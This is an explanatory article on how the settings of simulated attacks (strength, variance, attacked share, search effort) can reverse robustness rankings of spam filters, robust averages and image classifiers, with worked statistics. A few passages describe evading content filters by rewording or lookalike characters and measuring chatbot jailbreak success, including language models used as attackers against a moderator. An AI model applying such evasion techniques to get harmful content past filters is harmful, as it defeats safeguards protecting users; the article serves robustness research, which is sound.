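# How Parameter Choices in Simulated Attacks Affect Robustness Rankings

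## What a simulated robustness experiment measures

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone tampers with its inputs. People try to fool spam filters, malware scanners and face-recognition locks, so anyone choosing among such systems wants to know which is most robust. Researchers usually test this by simulating attacks on each system and ranking the systems by the results. They must first decide how the simulated attack behaves, and that decision can change the ranking.

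*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic attack on a platform's content filter. The filter flags a harmful message, the user rewords it without changing the meaning, and the new version gets through. The original is the clean sample and the reworded version is the adversarial sample. The user can swap single characters (a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one that looks the same), replace a word, or rewrite the sentence, so that "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today".

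### From threat model to ranking

Suppose a messaging company has to choose between several spam filters. Its researchers start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For example, the attacker might want spam delivered, know only whether each message got through, and be free to change up to five characters per message. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. The researchers then fix the attack settings and generate altered versions of test messages whose correct labels they know. They run every filter on the altered messages, compute a score for each filter and rank the filters by score.

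In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli applied these steps to eight candidate spam filters, which combined each of two learning algorithms with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. Their imagined spammer knew the weight each filter gave every word and could change a limited number of words per email, either by inserting words typical of legitimate mail or by disguising words typical of spam. The best attack is easy to compute against a filter that simply adds up word weights. The spammer goes through the vocabulary from the heaviest weight to the lightest, inserting or disguising each word whose absence or presence counts against the email, until they reach the limit.

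The eight filters performed about equally well with no words changed, but their scores fell at very different rates under attack. A logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) with the 20,000-word vocabulary stayed clearly ahead of the rest, though every filter's score reached zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words. The experiment could therefore rank the filters only under attacks strong enough to separate their scores but too weak to make them all fail.

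### Strength, variance and attacked share

Attack strength is how far an attack may change an input or a system. For the spammer, it is the number of words he or she may change. Image researchers write the limit as ε, and in one common version no pixel may change by more than ε. If a filter gives each message a numerical score, δ can stand for the number of points an alteration takes off that score.

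Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 100 and blocks everything at 50 or above, and a batch of spam messages all score 70. If each alteration lowers the score by exactly 15 points, the messages all land at 55 and the filter blocks every one. Real alterations work better on some messages than on others. If the drops still average 15 points but follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, τ, of 10, about 31% of the messages lose more than 20 points and get through. The average strength is the same in both cases, but the second has a higher attack variance, which is how much the effect of an attack differs from one attacked input to the next.

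The attacked share, p, is the proportion of inputs, training examples or participants that the attacker controls. Biggio and colleagues build it into their data model as a yes-or-no marker on each sample, with a separate probability of "yes" for legitimate and for malicious samples. In the spam experiment they set it to 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, so the spammer altered every spam message. A filter in service would more likely see a mixture, and its detection rate on spam would then be

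(1 − p) × (rate on unaltered spam) + p × (rate on altered spam).

Suppose filter A catches 98% of unaltered spam and 60% of altered spam, while filter B catches 94% and 80%. If spammers alter a tenth of their messages, A catches 94.2% of all spam and B catches 92.6%. If they alter half, A catches 79% and B catches 87%. This is called a ranking reversal, where a change in the attack settings changes which of two systems counts as more robust.

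Rankings can also reverse with real software. In another experiment, Biggio and colleagues compared two versions of a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. The version that performed slightly better with clean training data performed worse than the other once planted samples made up about 1% of the training data.

### Scores, sweeps and rank correlation

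The most common score is robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard for image classifiers, defines it as the fraction of inputs that a classifier gets right under every change the threat model permits. Equivalently, robust accuracy at limit ε is the share of inputs for which the smallest change that fools the classifier is larger than ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this second form because it gives the whole robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε, whereas a leaderboard normally reports one point on that curve.

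A sweep is a set of experiments that steps a setting through a range of values. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) contains a sweep close to the running example. It compares four versions of a phishing filter, all built on the small language model DistilBERT, at varying levels of character changes.

Attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy add up to 100% when both are calculated over all test inputs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) calculates ASR this way, dividing the number of inputs misclassified within the limit by the number of all test inputs. Chai and colleagues divide by the number of adversarial samples instead, and an attacker has no reason to make one from a message that the filter already missed. This choice of denominator can change which filter ranks higher. Suppose one filter catches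 950 of 1,000 clean spam messages, and alterations get 285 of those past it. Its ASR is 30% by the second method, and its robust accuracy is 66.5%. Another filter catches only 800, and alterations get 160 of those past it, so its ASR is 20% and its robust accuracy is 64%. The second filter does better on ASR but worse on robust accuracy, mainly because ASR leaves out the 200 messages it missed before any were altered.

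Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" (ASR) is a misleading name when applied to chatbots, because it measures the share of attack goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked. A goal might be to extract instructions for a phishing site. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any one of k attempts succeeds (ASR@k), so more attempts alone can raise the ASR.

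To compare two whole rankings, researchers use a rank correlation, a number from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Here are invented results for four filters under a weak and a strong attack:

| Filter | Robust accuracy, weak attack | Robust accuracy, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% (1st) | 40% (3rd) |
| B | 90% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| C | 85% (3rd) | 55% (2nd) |
| D | 80% (4th) | 30% (4th) |

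Four filters make six pairs. Four pairs (A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D) keep their order under the strong attack and two (A–B, A–C) reverse. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33. Spearman's coefficient, also common, is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)) for n systems. The rank differences here are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 6 and the coefficient is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

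Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the list, which is usually what a buyer cares about. If the top two of twenty filters swap places and the rest keep their order, Kendall's coefficient is still 0.99, even though the company would buy a different filter.

### Search effort and chance

Attack effort, which is easy to confuse with attack strength, is how hard the attacker searches within the allowed limits. At each step of a typical attack on an image classifier, the software calculates which small change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, makes that change, and pulls the result back inside the limit if necessary. Adding steps, restarts from random points or queries to the system increases effort without changing ε.

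Stopping the search early can have a very large effect on the result. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, kept the limit fixed and raised the number of steps from 10 to 200. One image model kept 60.1% of its correct answers after the short search but only 8.4% after the long one. Another model's share fell by only 2.0 percentage points. Stopping early is understandable, because the longer search took 41 GPU-hours for the study's 42 models and the shorter one took about 2.

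Changing the limit alters the quantity that researchers are trying to estimate, while changing the effort mostly affects how good the estimate is. A search can miss a successful alteration, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, as Croce and colleagues stress. Researchers cannot calculate the true figure exactly for networks of realistic size. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the search was too short. They also see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

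That last argument applies to an attacker who has a copy of the model. It applies less well to a spammer if the messaging service blocks the account after twenty tries, and in that case the threat model should include a cap on effort. Either way, papers need to report the two settings separately. Scionis and colleagues do this by estimating the full curve over ε at three fixed query budgets.

Effort also depends on the quality of the attacker's tools. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best result that any tested attack achieved, and the same attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. *EvoHarmBench* (2026), which used language models as attackers, reports success rates of 73.0%, 39.9% and 12.3% against the same content moderator, depending on which model rewrote the text. The model with the lowest rate mostly refused the task or wrote harmless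 versions.

Attack variance is easily confused with run-to-run variation, which is how much a measured result changes when someone repeats the same experiment with new random choices. In the example of the filter with a threshold of 50, the 10-point spread in the effect of alterations comes from the attack itself, so testing a million messages instead of a thousand would not reduce it. More data does reduce run-to-run variation. If a filter's true robust accuracy is 66%, a test on 1,000 randomly drawn messages will typically miss it by about 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead over a rival in a single run is very weak evidence that the filter is more robust. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a confidence interval accounts only for this kind of chance error. It cannot fix a comparison between two numbers that measure different things.

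### Why researchers simulate attacks

Robustness is hard to measure by observing real attackers, partly because malicious samples can be scarce. For their network experiment, Biggio and colleagues had 1,699,822 legitimate packets from five days of traffic at one web server, but they relied on a public set of 205 malicious samples. Successful attacks are also hard to detect, because a message that fools the filter looks to the operator like ordinary mail and can count as a failure only after somebody reads and labels it. Nobody controls the conditions, either. Spammers choose their targets and change tactics when blocked, so two filters in service rarely face the same attacks, and a difference in their records may reflect the attackers more than the filters.

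A designer wants to find a system's weaknesses before release, when no attacks on it exist yet. The usual test on held-back data offers little help, since it assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, and an intelligent opponent works to make that false. Biggio and colleagues therefore describe simulation as a what-if analysis, in which the designer imagines plausible attackers and measures the damage each would do. Even where there is no attacker, a deliberate search can expose failures that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion runs, which a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching.

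Some experiments fall between laboratory and field studies because they test real systems against alterations chosen by the researchers. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent original and altered spam to messaging apps on real phones and to commercial filtering services. They used a newly registered SIM card so that the sender's reputation could not affect the classification, and kept only alterations that survived delivery. Earlier work had reported detection rates above 99% for classifiers in the laboratory, but every system in this study missed more than 5% of spam, and all were vulnerable to altered messages.

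### Stable settings and realistic attacks

Anyone who wants to act on a simulated ranking needs to know whether it holds under different settings and whether the simulated attacks resemble those the system will face.

Changing an attack's settings can change the rankings. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the value that the RobustBench leaderboard uses, 17 defences for a standard set of small images shifted by at least five places. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) bears on whether simulated attacks resemble real ones. It examined disguises in real phishing emails and the scores that the open-source filter SpamAssassin gave those emails. Lookalike letters, which are common in simulated attacks, had no statistically significant association with the score. The result is correlational and covers one filter at one time, so it does not prove that lookalike letters are useless,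 but it suggests that a technique's popularity in the laboratory is a poor guide to its effect in the field.

Answering one question does not answer the other. A ranking could stay the same across every tested number of character changes and still be no use to the messaging company, whose spammers rewrite whole sentences. Carlini and colleagues accept that limits such as ε match real threats imperfectly, but argue that a system which fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. This is a fair reason to reject a single bad system, but a much weaker reason to expect the order among several systems to carry over to realistic attacks.

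## Theory: why a change of settings can reverse a ranking

A website that collects product reviews could combine the scores into one rating by publishing their mean or their median, which is the middle score when they are sorted. If some reviews are fake, both ratings will probably be off, and which one is further off depends on how many fakes there are and what scores they give. This choice is much simpler than the one between spam filters, but we can calculate each rating's error with a formula and so work out where the ranking reverses and why.

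### The contamination model

Suppose the website measures each score as a distance from the rating the product deserves, and uses the standard deviation of honest scores as its unit. Honest scores then follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0, 1) for short. Each score has a probability p of being fake, and fake scores follow a bell curve of their own, N(δ, τ²), with mean δ and standard deviation τ. All the scores together follow the mixture

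(1 − p) × N(0, 1) + p × N(δ, τ²).

Here δ is the attack strength, τ² the attack variance and p the attacked share. The correct rating is 0 regardless of these settings.

Statisticians call this a contamination model and developed it to study accidental errors rather than attacks. In 1960 John Tukey examined data in which a small share of the values had the same centre as the rest but three times the standard deviation (δ = 0 and τ = 3), as Kafadar (2003) recounts in *John Tukey and Robustness*. Peter Huber generalised the model in 1964 by letting the contaminated share follow any distribution. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, describe Huber's version as standard. Contamination is common even without an attacker. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gathered reports on engineering, industrial, medical and earthquake data and concluded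 that 5–10% of the values in a typical data set are wrong.

### The error of the mean and of the median

If the website repeated the exercise with many fresh batches of n scores, its rating would vary slightly from batch to batch. The bias of a rating method is the gap between its average result and the truth. Its variance is the average squared distance of the results from their average. Its mean squared error is the average squared distance of the results from the truth, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

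Honest scores average 0 and fake scores average δ, so the mean of a batch comes out at pδ on average, and that is its bias. The variance of a single score has two sources. Scores vary within each group, which contributes (1 − p) + pτ², and the two groups have different centres, which contributes p(1 − p)δ². Averaging n independent scores divides this variance by n but does nothing to the bias. The mean squared error of the mean is therefore

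p²δ² + [(1 − p) + pτ² + p(1 − p)δ²] / n.

The median takes two steps. In a large sample it settles at the point m that has half of the mixture below it, so m solves

(1 − p) Φ(m) + p Φ((m − δ)/τ) = 1/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that an N(0, 1) score falls below x. Since the truth is 0, m is the bias. For the variance in large samples, Amemiya, in *Advanced Econometrics*, gives 1/(4nf²), where f is the density of the scores at the median. The more tightly scores crowd around the middle, the less the middle score moves from one batch to the next. In this model

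f = (1 − p) φ(m) + (p/τ) φ((m − δ)/τ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and the mean squared error is approximately m² + 1/(4nf²). With 100 scores the approximation overstates the variance by one or two percent, which is too little to affect any comparison below.

### How each setting reverses the order

These are the errors for batches of 100 scores:

| Share p | Strength δ | Spread τ | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
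|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | **0.010** | 0.016 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | **0.013** | 0.018 |
| 5% | 3 | 1 | 0.037 | **0.022** |
| 1% | 3 | 1 | **0.012** | 0.016 |
| 5% | 0 | 3 | **0.014** | 0.017 |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | 0.022 | **0.017** |

Without fakes, the median has 57% more error than the mean because it uses only the order of the scores and ignores their exact values. Whether its protection against fakes justifies the extra error depends on the attack.

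Raising the strength δ from 1 to 3 reverses the order because the bias of the mean grows in proportion to δ, from 0.05 to 0.15, while the bias of the median grows only from 0.044 to 0.066. Once a fake score is well above the median, raising it further does not change the median. With 5% fakes and τ = 1, the errors of the mean and the median are equal at a strength of about 1.9.

Changing the attacked share can also reverse the ranking. At a strength of 3, the mean has the lower error when 1% of the scores are fake and the higher error when 5% are, and the order changes at about 2.4%. The squared bias of the mean is p²δ², so raising the share from 1% to 5% makes it 25 times as large.

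Attack variance can reverse the order even without bias. When δ = 0, the fakes are too high as often as they are too low, and both methods are right on average. But the variance of the mean contains pτ², so a few extreme scores in either direction make the mean vary widely from batch to batch, while the median barely changes. With 5% fakes, the order changes at a spread of about 3.9, and with more fakes it changes at a smaller spread. Hampel puts the mean behind the median at a share of 10% and a spread of 3, though the formulas give almost exactly a tie there, with the order changing at a share of 10.1%.

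These crossing points depend on one another, so there is no single critical strength. With τ = 1, the median takes the lead at a strength of about 5.6 if 1% of the scores are fake, 1.9 if 5% are and 1.3 if 10% are. Testing every strength up to 5 would therefore show a stable ranking if the share of fake scores were held at 1%, but a reversal if it were held at 5%.

The number of scores also affects the ranking, even when the attack stays the same. More scores reduce variance but not bias, so bias makes up more of the error as the batch grows. At a strength of 1 and a share of 5%, the mean has a lower error than the median only in batches of fewer than about 980 scores. With 10,000 scores, the mean's error is 0.0026 and the median's is 0.0021. A test on a small sample can therefore rank one system above another that would do better at full scale.

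By convention, the model makes each score fake with probability p, so the number of fakes varies between batches. An attacker with five accounts would instead produce exactly five fakes in every 100 scores, and the term p(1 − p)δ² would drop out. At a strength of 3, this lowers the error of the mean from 0.037 to 0.033, still well above that of the median.

In a system with a threshold, attack variance can help or hinder the attacker. It helped against the earlier spam filter, where alterations that took off 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, got 31% of the messages past a 20-point margin. If they had taken off 25 points on average, the same standard deviation would have lowered the share that gets through from 100% to 69%. If the alterations took off 18 points on average against a rival filter with the same margin, with a standard deviation of 2, only 16% of the messages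 would get through, even though the rival loses more points on average than the first filter. Ranking the two filters by average points lost would therefore give the wrong order for anyone who cares about how much spam is delivered.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is a statistical measure of robustness that seems to avoid the choice of settings. It is the largest share of the data that someone could replace with arbitrary values without being able to move the result as far as they like. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove that it is zero for the mean, because a single large enough fake score can move the mean any distance. For the median of 100 scores, it is 49%.

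No method can tolerate 50% dishonest scores if adding the same amount to every score adds that amount to its result. If half of the scores lie near 0 and the other half near a million, either half could be the honest one, and the data would look the same. A method that always stayed close to the honest scores would have to give two different answers to the same data.

The median is far more robust than the mean by breakdown point, yet the mean has the lower error in four of the six rows of the table. The breakdown point describes behavior under attacks of unlimited strength, so it is a poor guide to a comparison at moderate strengths. It also depends on the results being unbounded. According to the lecture notes, any method whose results stay within fixed bounds has a breakdown point of 100% by this definition. That would include every way of averaging scores on a site that allows only one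 to five stars.

A method can go badly wrong even below its breakdown point. *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation* (2015) bounds the bias of the median in this model at Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − p))), however strong the attack (Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a score). The bound is 0.07 when p is 5%, 0.32 at 20%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%. At 40% the median has not broken down, but an attacker can move it by almost one standard deviation of honest scores. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, thinks it is as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as it is to use a method with one below 5% without thinking.

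### When a stronger attack does less damage

So far a stronger attack has never reduced the error. That changes if the website throws out suspicious scores. Suppose it finds the median, discards every score more than 3 units away from it, and publishes the mean of the rest. With 5% fakes and τ = 1, the three methods have these biases in a very large sample:

| Strength δ | Mean | Median | Mean after discarding |
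|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | **0.044** | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.100 | **0.063** | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.066 | **0.062** |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.066 | **0.025** |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.066 | **0.002** |

The bias of the discarding rule peaks at a strength of about 2.2 and then falls almost to zero. At a strength of 2, most fakes are close enough to the honest scores that the rule keeps them, and they raise the average. At 6, nearly all of them are far enough away that the rule removes them. The rule would therefore rank behind the median in a test at 2 but look close to perfect in a test at 6.

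Many robust methods discard outlying scores gradually. Tukey's biweight, which Kafadar describes, is a weighted average in which a score at distance d from the current estimate gets the weight (1 − d²/c²)², and a score further away than c gets none. A score's pull on the estimate is roughly its distance times its weight. For the common choice c = 4.685, the pull is 0.91 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.34 at a distance of 2.1, and falls to 0.29 at a distance of 4. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, call the distance beyond which a score has no effect the rejection point. A sensitivity curve plots how much one extra value changes the result against that value's position. The curve for the mean is a straight line that keeps rising, and the curve for the median soon goes flat, but the curve for a method with a rejection point rises and then returns to zero.

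Klooster and Nielsen prove a general version of the contrast between the last two columns of the table. If all the outliers lie on one side, the median stays biased no matter how much data there is. A method like the biweight converges to the true value if the outliers lie outside the range of the good data and are not too numerous. Such methods generally have a lower breakdown point than the median, and so a weaker guarantee against unlimited attacks, but they have a smaller error against distant outliers. Ranking by breakdown point can therefore put the median ahead of methods that handle distant outliers better.

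The proof requires distant outliers. In practice, the method also has to estimate the spread of the honest scores from the same contaminated data to decide what counts as distant. Klooster and Nielsen show that the usual robust estimates of spread are typically too high. In the model here, when distant fakes make up 5% of the scores, they inflate one such estimate, the median absolute deviation, by about 6%. The cutoff then moves outwards by the same proportion, which leaves slightly more room for fakes.

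### Tukey's two measures of spread

The best-known reversal in this literature involves two measures of how spread out data are, and it happens when the contaminated share of the data is so small that most people would ignore it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the centre, and the mean deviation is the average distance. Around 1920 the statistician Ronald Fisher and the astronomer Arthur Eddington disagreed about which was better. Fisher pointed out that for perfectly normal data the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient, meaning that the standard deviation is as precise with 88 observations as the mean deviation is with 100.

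According to Kafadar, Tukey asked in his 1960 paper what would happen to this 88% efficiency if a few of the observations came from a bell curve with the same centre and three times the standard deviation. The efficiency rises, and it passes 100% when only a very small share of the observations come from the wider curve. Kafadar reports that Tukey put this share at 0.018 and that Huber later corrected it to 0.0018, the figure Hampel also gives.

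The corrected figure is easy to check. Formulas that Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014) tabulate in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference* give the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation as

¼ [3(1 + 80p)/(1 + 8p)² − 1] ÷ [(π/2)(1 + 8p)/(1 + 2p)² − 1].

At p = 0 the ratio is 0.876, which is Fisher's 88%. It reaches 1 at p ≈ 0.00175, so about two contaminated observations in a thousand are enough to reverse the order. Tukey's printed figure of 0.018 cannot be right, because the ratio there is already 1.70. The ratio climbs to about 2 at p = 0.05 and eventually falls, passing 1 again at p ≈ 0.52, when most of the data come from the wide curve. A sweep over the whole range would therefore show two reversals.

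The standard deviation is so sensitive because its precision depends on the fourth powers of the distances. An observation from the wide curve is typically three times as far out as the others, so it counts 81 times as much. An analyst would probably not notice the problem, since two such observations in a thousand hardly change how the data look. Huber regards this as Tukey's main insight. Analysts will notice gross contamination and deal with it, so the practical danger lies in contamination they can barely detect.

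### When one system leads at every setting

One system dominates another over a range of settings if its error is never higher in that range and is lower somewhere in it. A buyer who knows that one filter dominates another doesn't need to know which settings are realistic, as long as the realistic ones fall within the range.

When a system judges each input separately, it is easy to check whether it dominates another across all values of the attacked share, p. By the formula given earlier, a spam filter's detection rate is a straight line in p. Two straight lines cross at most once, so a filter that leads at p = 0 and at p = 1 also leads everywhere in between. In the earlier example, filter A leads at one end and filter B at the other, and the two tie when spammers alter one message in six. Checking only the endpoints is not enough when inputs affect one another, as they do in a mean (whose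 error contains p²) or in a model that learns from partly poisoned data.

No such shortcut exists for strength. The median and the discarding rule both have zero bias at δ = 0, and the discarding rule has a much smaller bias at δ = 6. The median has the smaller bias at every strength between 0 and about 2.9, so testing only δ = 0 and δ = 6 could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the discarding rule is at least as good throughout. One image classifier dominates another on strength if its robustness curve is at least as high at every ε and higher at some, so neither dominates if their curves cross.

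Whether one rule dominates another over a range of attack strengths may also depend on other settings, such as batch size. The previous comparison was of bias, which determines the ranking in very large samples. In batches of 100, variance also matters, and the discarding rule has a lower variance than the median because it keeps nearly all the honest scores. With 5% fakes and τ = 1, its mean squared error is below the median's at every attack strength, so it dominates the median in these batches but not in very large ones. The errors are about 0.010 for the discarding rule and 0.016 for the median without an attack, and about 0.019 and 0.021 at the strength where the discarding rule does worst.

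One method rarely beats the others at every plausible setting, because a method that is optimal for clean data usually relies on the data being clean. Gerstenberger and Vogel compared three measures of spread on a family of bell curves whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. The mean deviation was the most efficient up to 8 degrees of freedom, Gini's mean difference (the average distance between all pairs of observations) from 9 to 40, and the standard deviation above that. When Gini's measure was not the best, it was a close second in every case they considered relevant, which may be almost as good for a user. Hampel describes a similar compromise for averages. When contaminated values have three times the normal spread, a mean that leaves out the top and bottom 6% of the values keeps more than about 95% of the attainable efficiency at every share of contamination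 from 0 to 10%, while the ordinary mean drops to about 70%.

### An attacker who responds to the defence

All of these comparisons fix the settings first and then apply the same attack to every system. This matches how accidental errors occur, since a misplaced decimal point doesn't depend on how the analyst plans to average the data. But a person who wants to move a rating can find out or guess how the website calculates it and choose δ, τ and p accordingly.

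An attacker does the most damage to a plain mean by posting the most extreme scores the site accepts, but the discarding rule would remove those scores. Against that rule, the attacker does better to give every fake the same score, just inside the cutoff of 3. With 5% fakes, this produces a bias of about 0.155, which is twice the largest bias from fakes with τ = 1 and slightly more than the same scores would cause in a plain mean. Reducing the attack variance makes the attack more harmful because fewer fakes fall outside the cutoff. It also means that the discarding rule no longer dominates the median in batches of 100. An attacker who aims at 2.8, to allow for chance movements of the median, would push the discarding rule's error above 0.03, while the median's would stay at 0.022.

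Schroth and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They study networks of computers that train a model together and combine their updates with a robust average. For a given averaging method, the attacker works out which false value would change the result the most and submits it from every computer the attacker controls. To find that value, the attacker uses the sensitivity curve, which Tukey proposed for studying how estimators behave.

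The contamination model also assumes that fake scores are independent of one another and of the honest ones. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) drops this assumption. Its dishonest experts know the truth, see everybody else's reports and act together, and the designer must choose the averaging rule before they act. If there are at most k dishonest experts, and they make up a small enough part of the group, the best rule in the worst case is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. That result holds when each report is either "high" or "low" and the penalty is the absolute error. With squared error the best rule takes a different form, so the ranking of defences can depend on how the designer scores errors, even when each defence faces its worst-case attack.

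Letting the attacker respond also makes it harder to define a fair comparison. Schroth and colleagues note that attacks built to exploit one averaging method can be very effective against it and fail against others. If a researcher tunes an attack to one defence and runs it unchanged against others, the ranking will tend to be unfair to the first. Tuning a separate attack to each defence avoids this, but then the systems no longer face the same δ, τ and p, and the comparison depends on the researcher having searched equally hard for an effective attack on each.

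## Experiments on image classifiers: attack strength and search effort

Formulas give the errors of a mean and a median, but nobody has such a formula for a large image classifier, so researchers have to attack the classifier and count its mistakes. They can test whether the attack's size limit or the length of the search reorders the ranking by changing one and keeping the other fixed.

Most of these experiments use either CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny labelled photographs of ten kinds of object, or ImageNet, a public collection of larger labelled photographs in a thousand classes. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so a limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 steps, a change that is hard to see.

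### Robustness curves

Biggio and colleagues had already plotted the scores of their spam filters against the number of changed words. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, gave such plots a formal definition. For a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y, the robustness curve is

R(ε) = P(some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y).

R(0) is the ordinary error rate. The curve never falls as the limit grows, because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does. Each input raises the curve once, at the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier misclassify it.

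Two curves cross when these distances are spread out differently. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers that make no mistakes on clean data. The first classifier's boundary is close to half of the points and far from the rest, while the second's is a moderate distance from all of them. At some limit ε, the first has a robust error of 50% and the second has 0%. At 2ε, the first still has 50%, but the second has 100%.

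The curve also depends on how the researcher measures distance. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any one colour value, ℓ1 is the sum of all the changes, and ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a linear classifier, which decides by a weighted sum of its inputs, Göpfert and colleagues prove that switching measures only stretches or squeezes the curve sideways. The amount of stretching depends on the classifier's weights, so two linear classifiers can have curves that cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞. Risse and colleagues construct such a pair. If the classifier's decision boundary is curved, switching measures can also change the curve's shape. For example, if every point lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary, the ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a single limit, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves can climb in steps.

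### Attacks that look for the smallest change

A fixed-budget attack searches for an error within a given ε, which yields one point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose the smallest changes it finds for five images are 0, 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 colour steps, where 0 means the classifier was already wrong. Robust accuracy is then 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255, and the researcher can read off the accuracy at any other limit without running the attack again.

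Scionis and colleagues built one of these attacks from a popular fixed-budget method. The attack starts with a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary, based on how quickly the classifier's scores change as the pixels change. It then tightens its limit on the size of the change towards the smallest successful change so far whenever a step causes an error, and loosens the limit and tries again whenever a step fails.

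Like any attack, this one gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds for each image brings the estimate closer to the true value. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues) did this with 102 implementations of 20 attacks, and no single implementation matched the combined result.

### Five training methods at three limits

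Risse and colleagues compared small networks that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 in five ways. Standard training ignores attacks. Adversarial training (AT) attacks the training images and teaches the network to classify the altered versions. KW, named after its inventors Kolter and Wong, minimises a mathematical upper bound on the damage that any permitted change could do. MMR + AT combines adversarial training with a penalty that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, and MMR-UNIV pushes it away under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at once. These are the robust errors under ℓ∞, where lower is better:

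| Training method | Error at ε = 1/255 | Error at ε = 4/255 | Error at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| AT | **38%** | 68% | 92% |
| KW | 43% | **57%** | **73%** |
| MMR + AT | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR-UNIV | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 but the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. Four of the six pairs among those four methods reverse order between the smallest and largest limits, which gives a Kendall coefficient of −0.33. Reversing the 1/255 ranking would therefore predict the 8/255 ranking better than using it unchanged. All three limits are ordinary choices, since ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10 usually use 10/255 or less.

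AT ranks last at 8/255 by only one percentage point, which is too little to conclude that it is worse there than MMR-UNIV. KW's 19-point lead over AT is far too large to be due to chance in a test on the full set of test images. A more serious concern is that the standard step-by-step attack used to measure the errors may underestimate them. If it worked less well on one method than on another, the true error curves would cross at a different attack strength. The networks also have only four trainable layers, so their ranking is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on modern models.

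The limit used in training may itself affect the shape of a curve. On pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, the curve for MMR + AT changes slope near ε = 0.1, the limit its developers used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that this could be a kind of overfitting. If training moves the boundary just far enough to put the images out of an attack's reach at 0.1, the model will look robust at that limit but not at a slightly larger one.

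### How often two classifiers can swap places

The table contains a few reversals, but a pair of classifiers can in general have any number of them. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite, disjoint sets of limits, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every limit in the first set and the other has it at every limit in the second.

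A version with seven points on a line shows how the proof works. Classifier A puts its boundary at −4 and classifier B at 4. Each labels everything left of its boundary 0 and everything right of it 1. Four points with the label 0 lie left of A's boundary, two of them 1.5 units away from it and two 3.5 units away. Three points with the label 1 lie right of B's boundary, one of them 0.5 units away from it and two 2.5 units away. Both classifiers label all seven points correctly. An attack of strength 4 or less can push a point across the nearer boundary but never across the other one, because the boundaries are 8 units apart.

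| Attack strength | Errors of A | Errors of B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | B |

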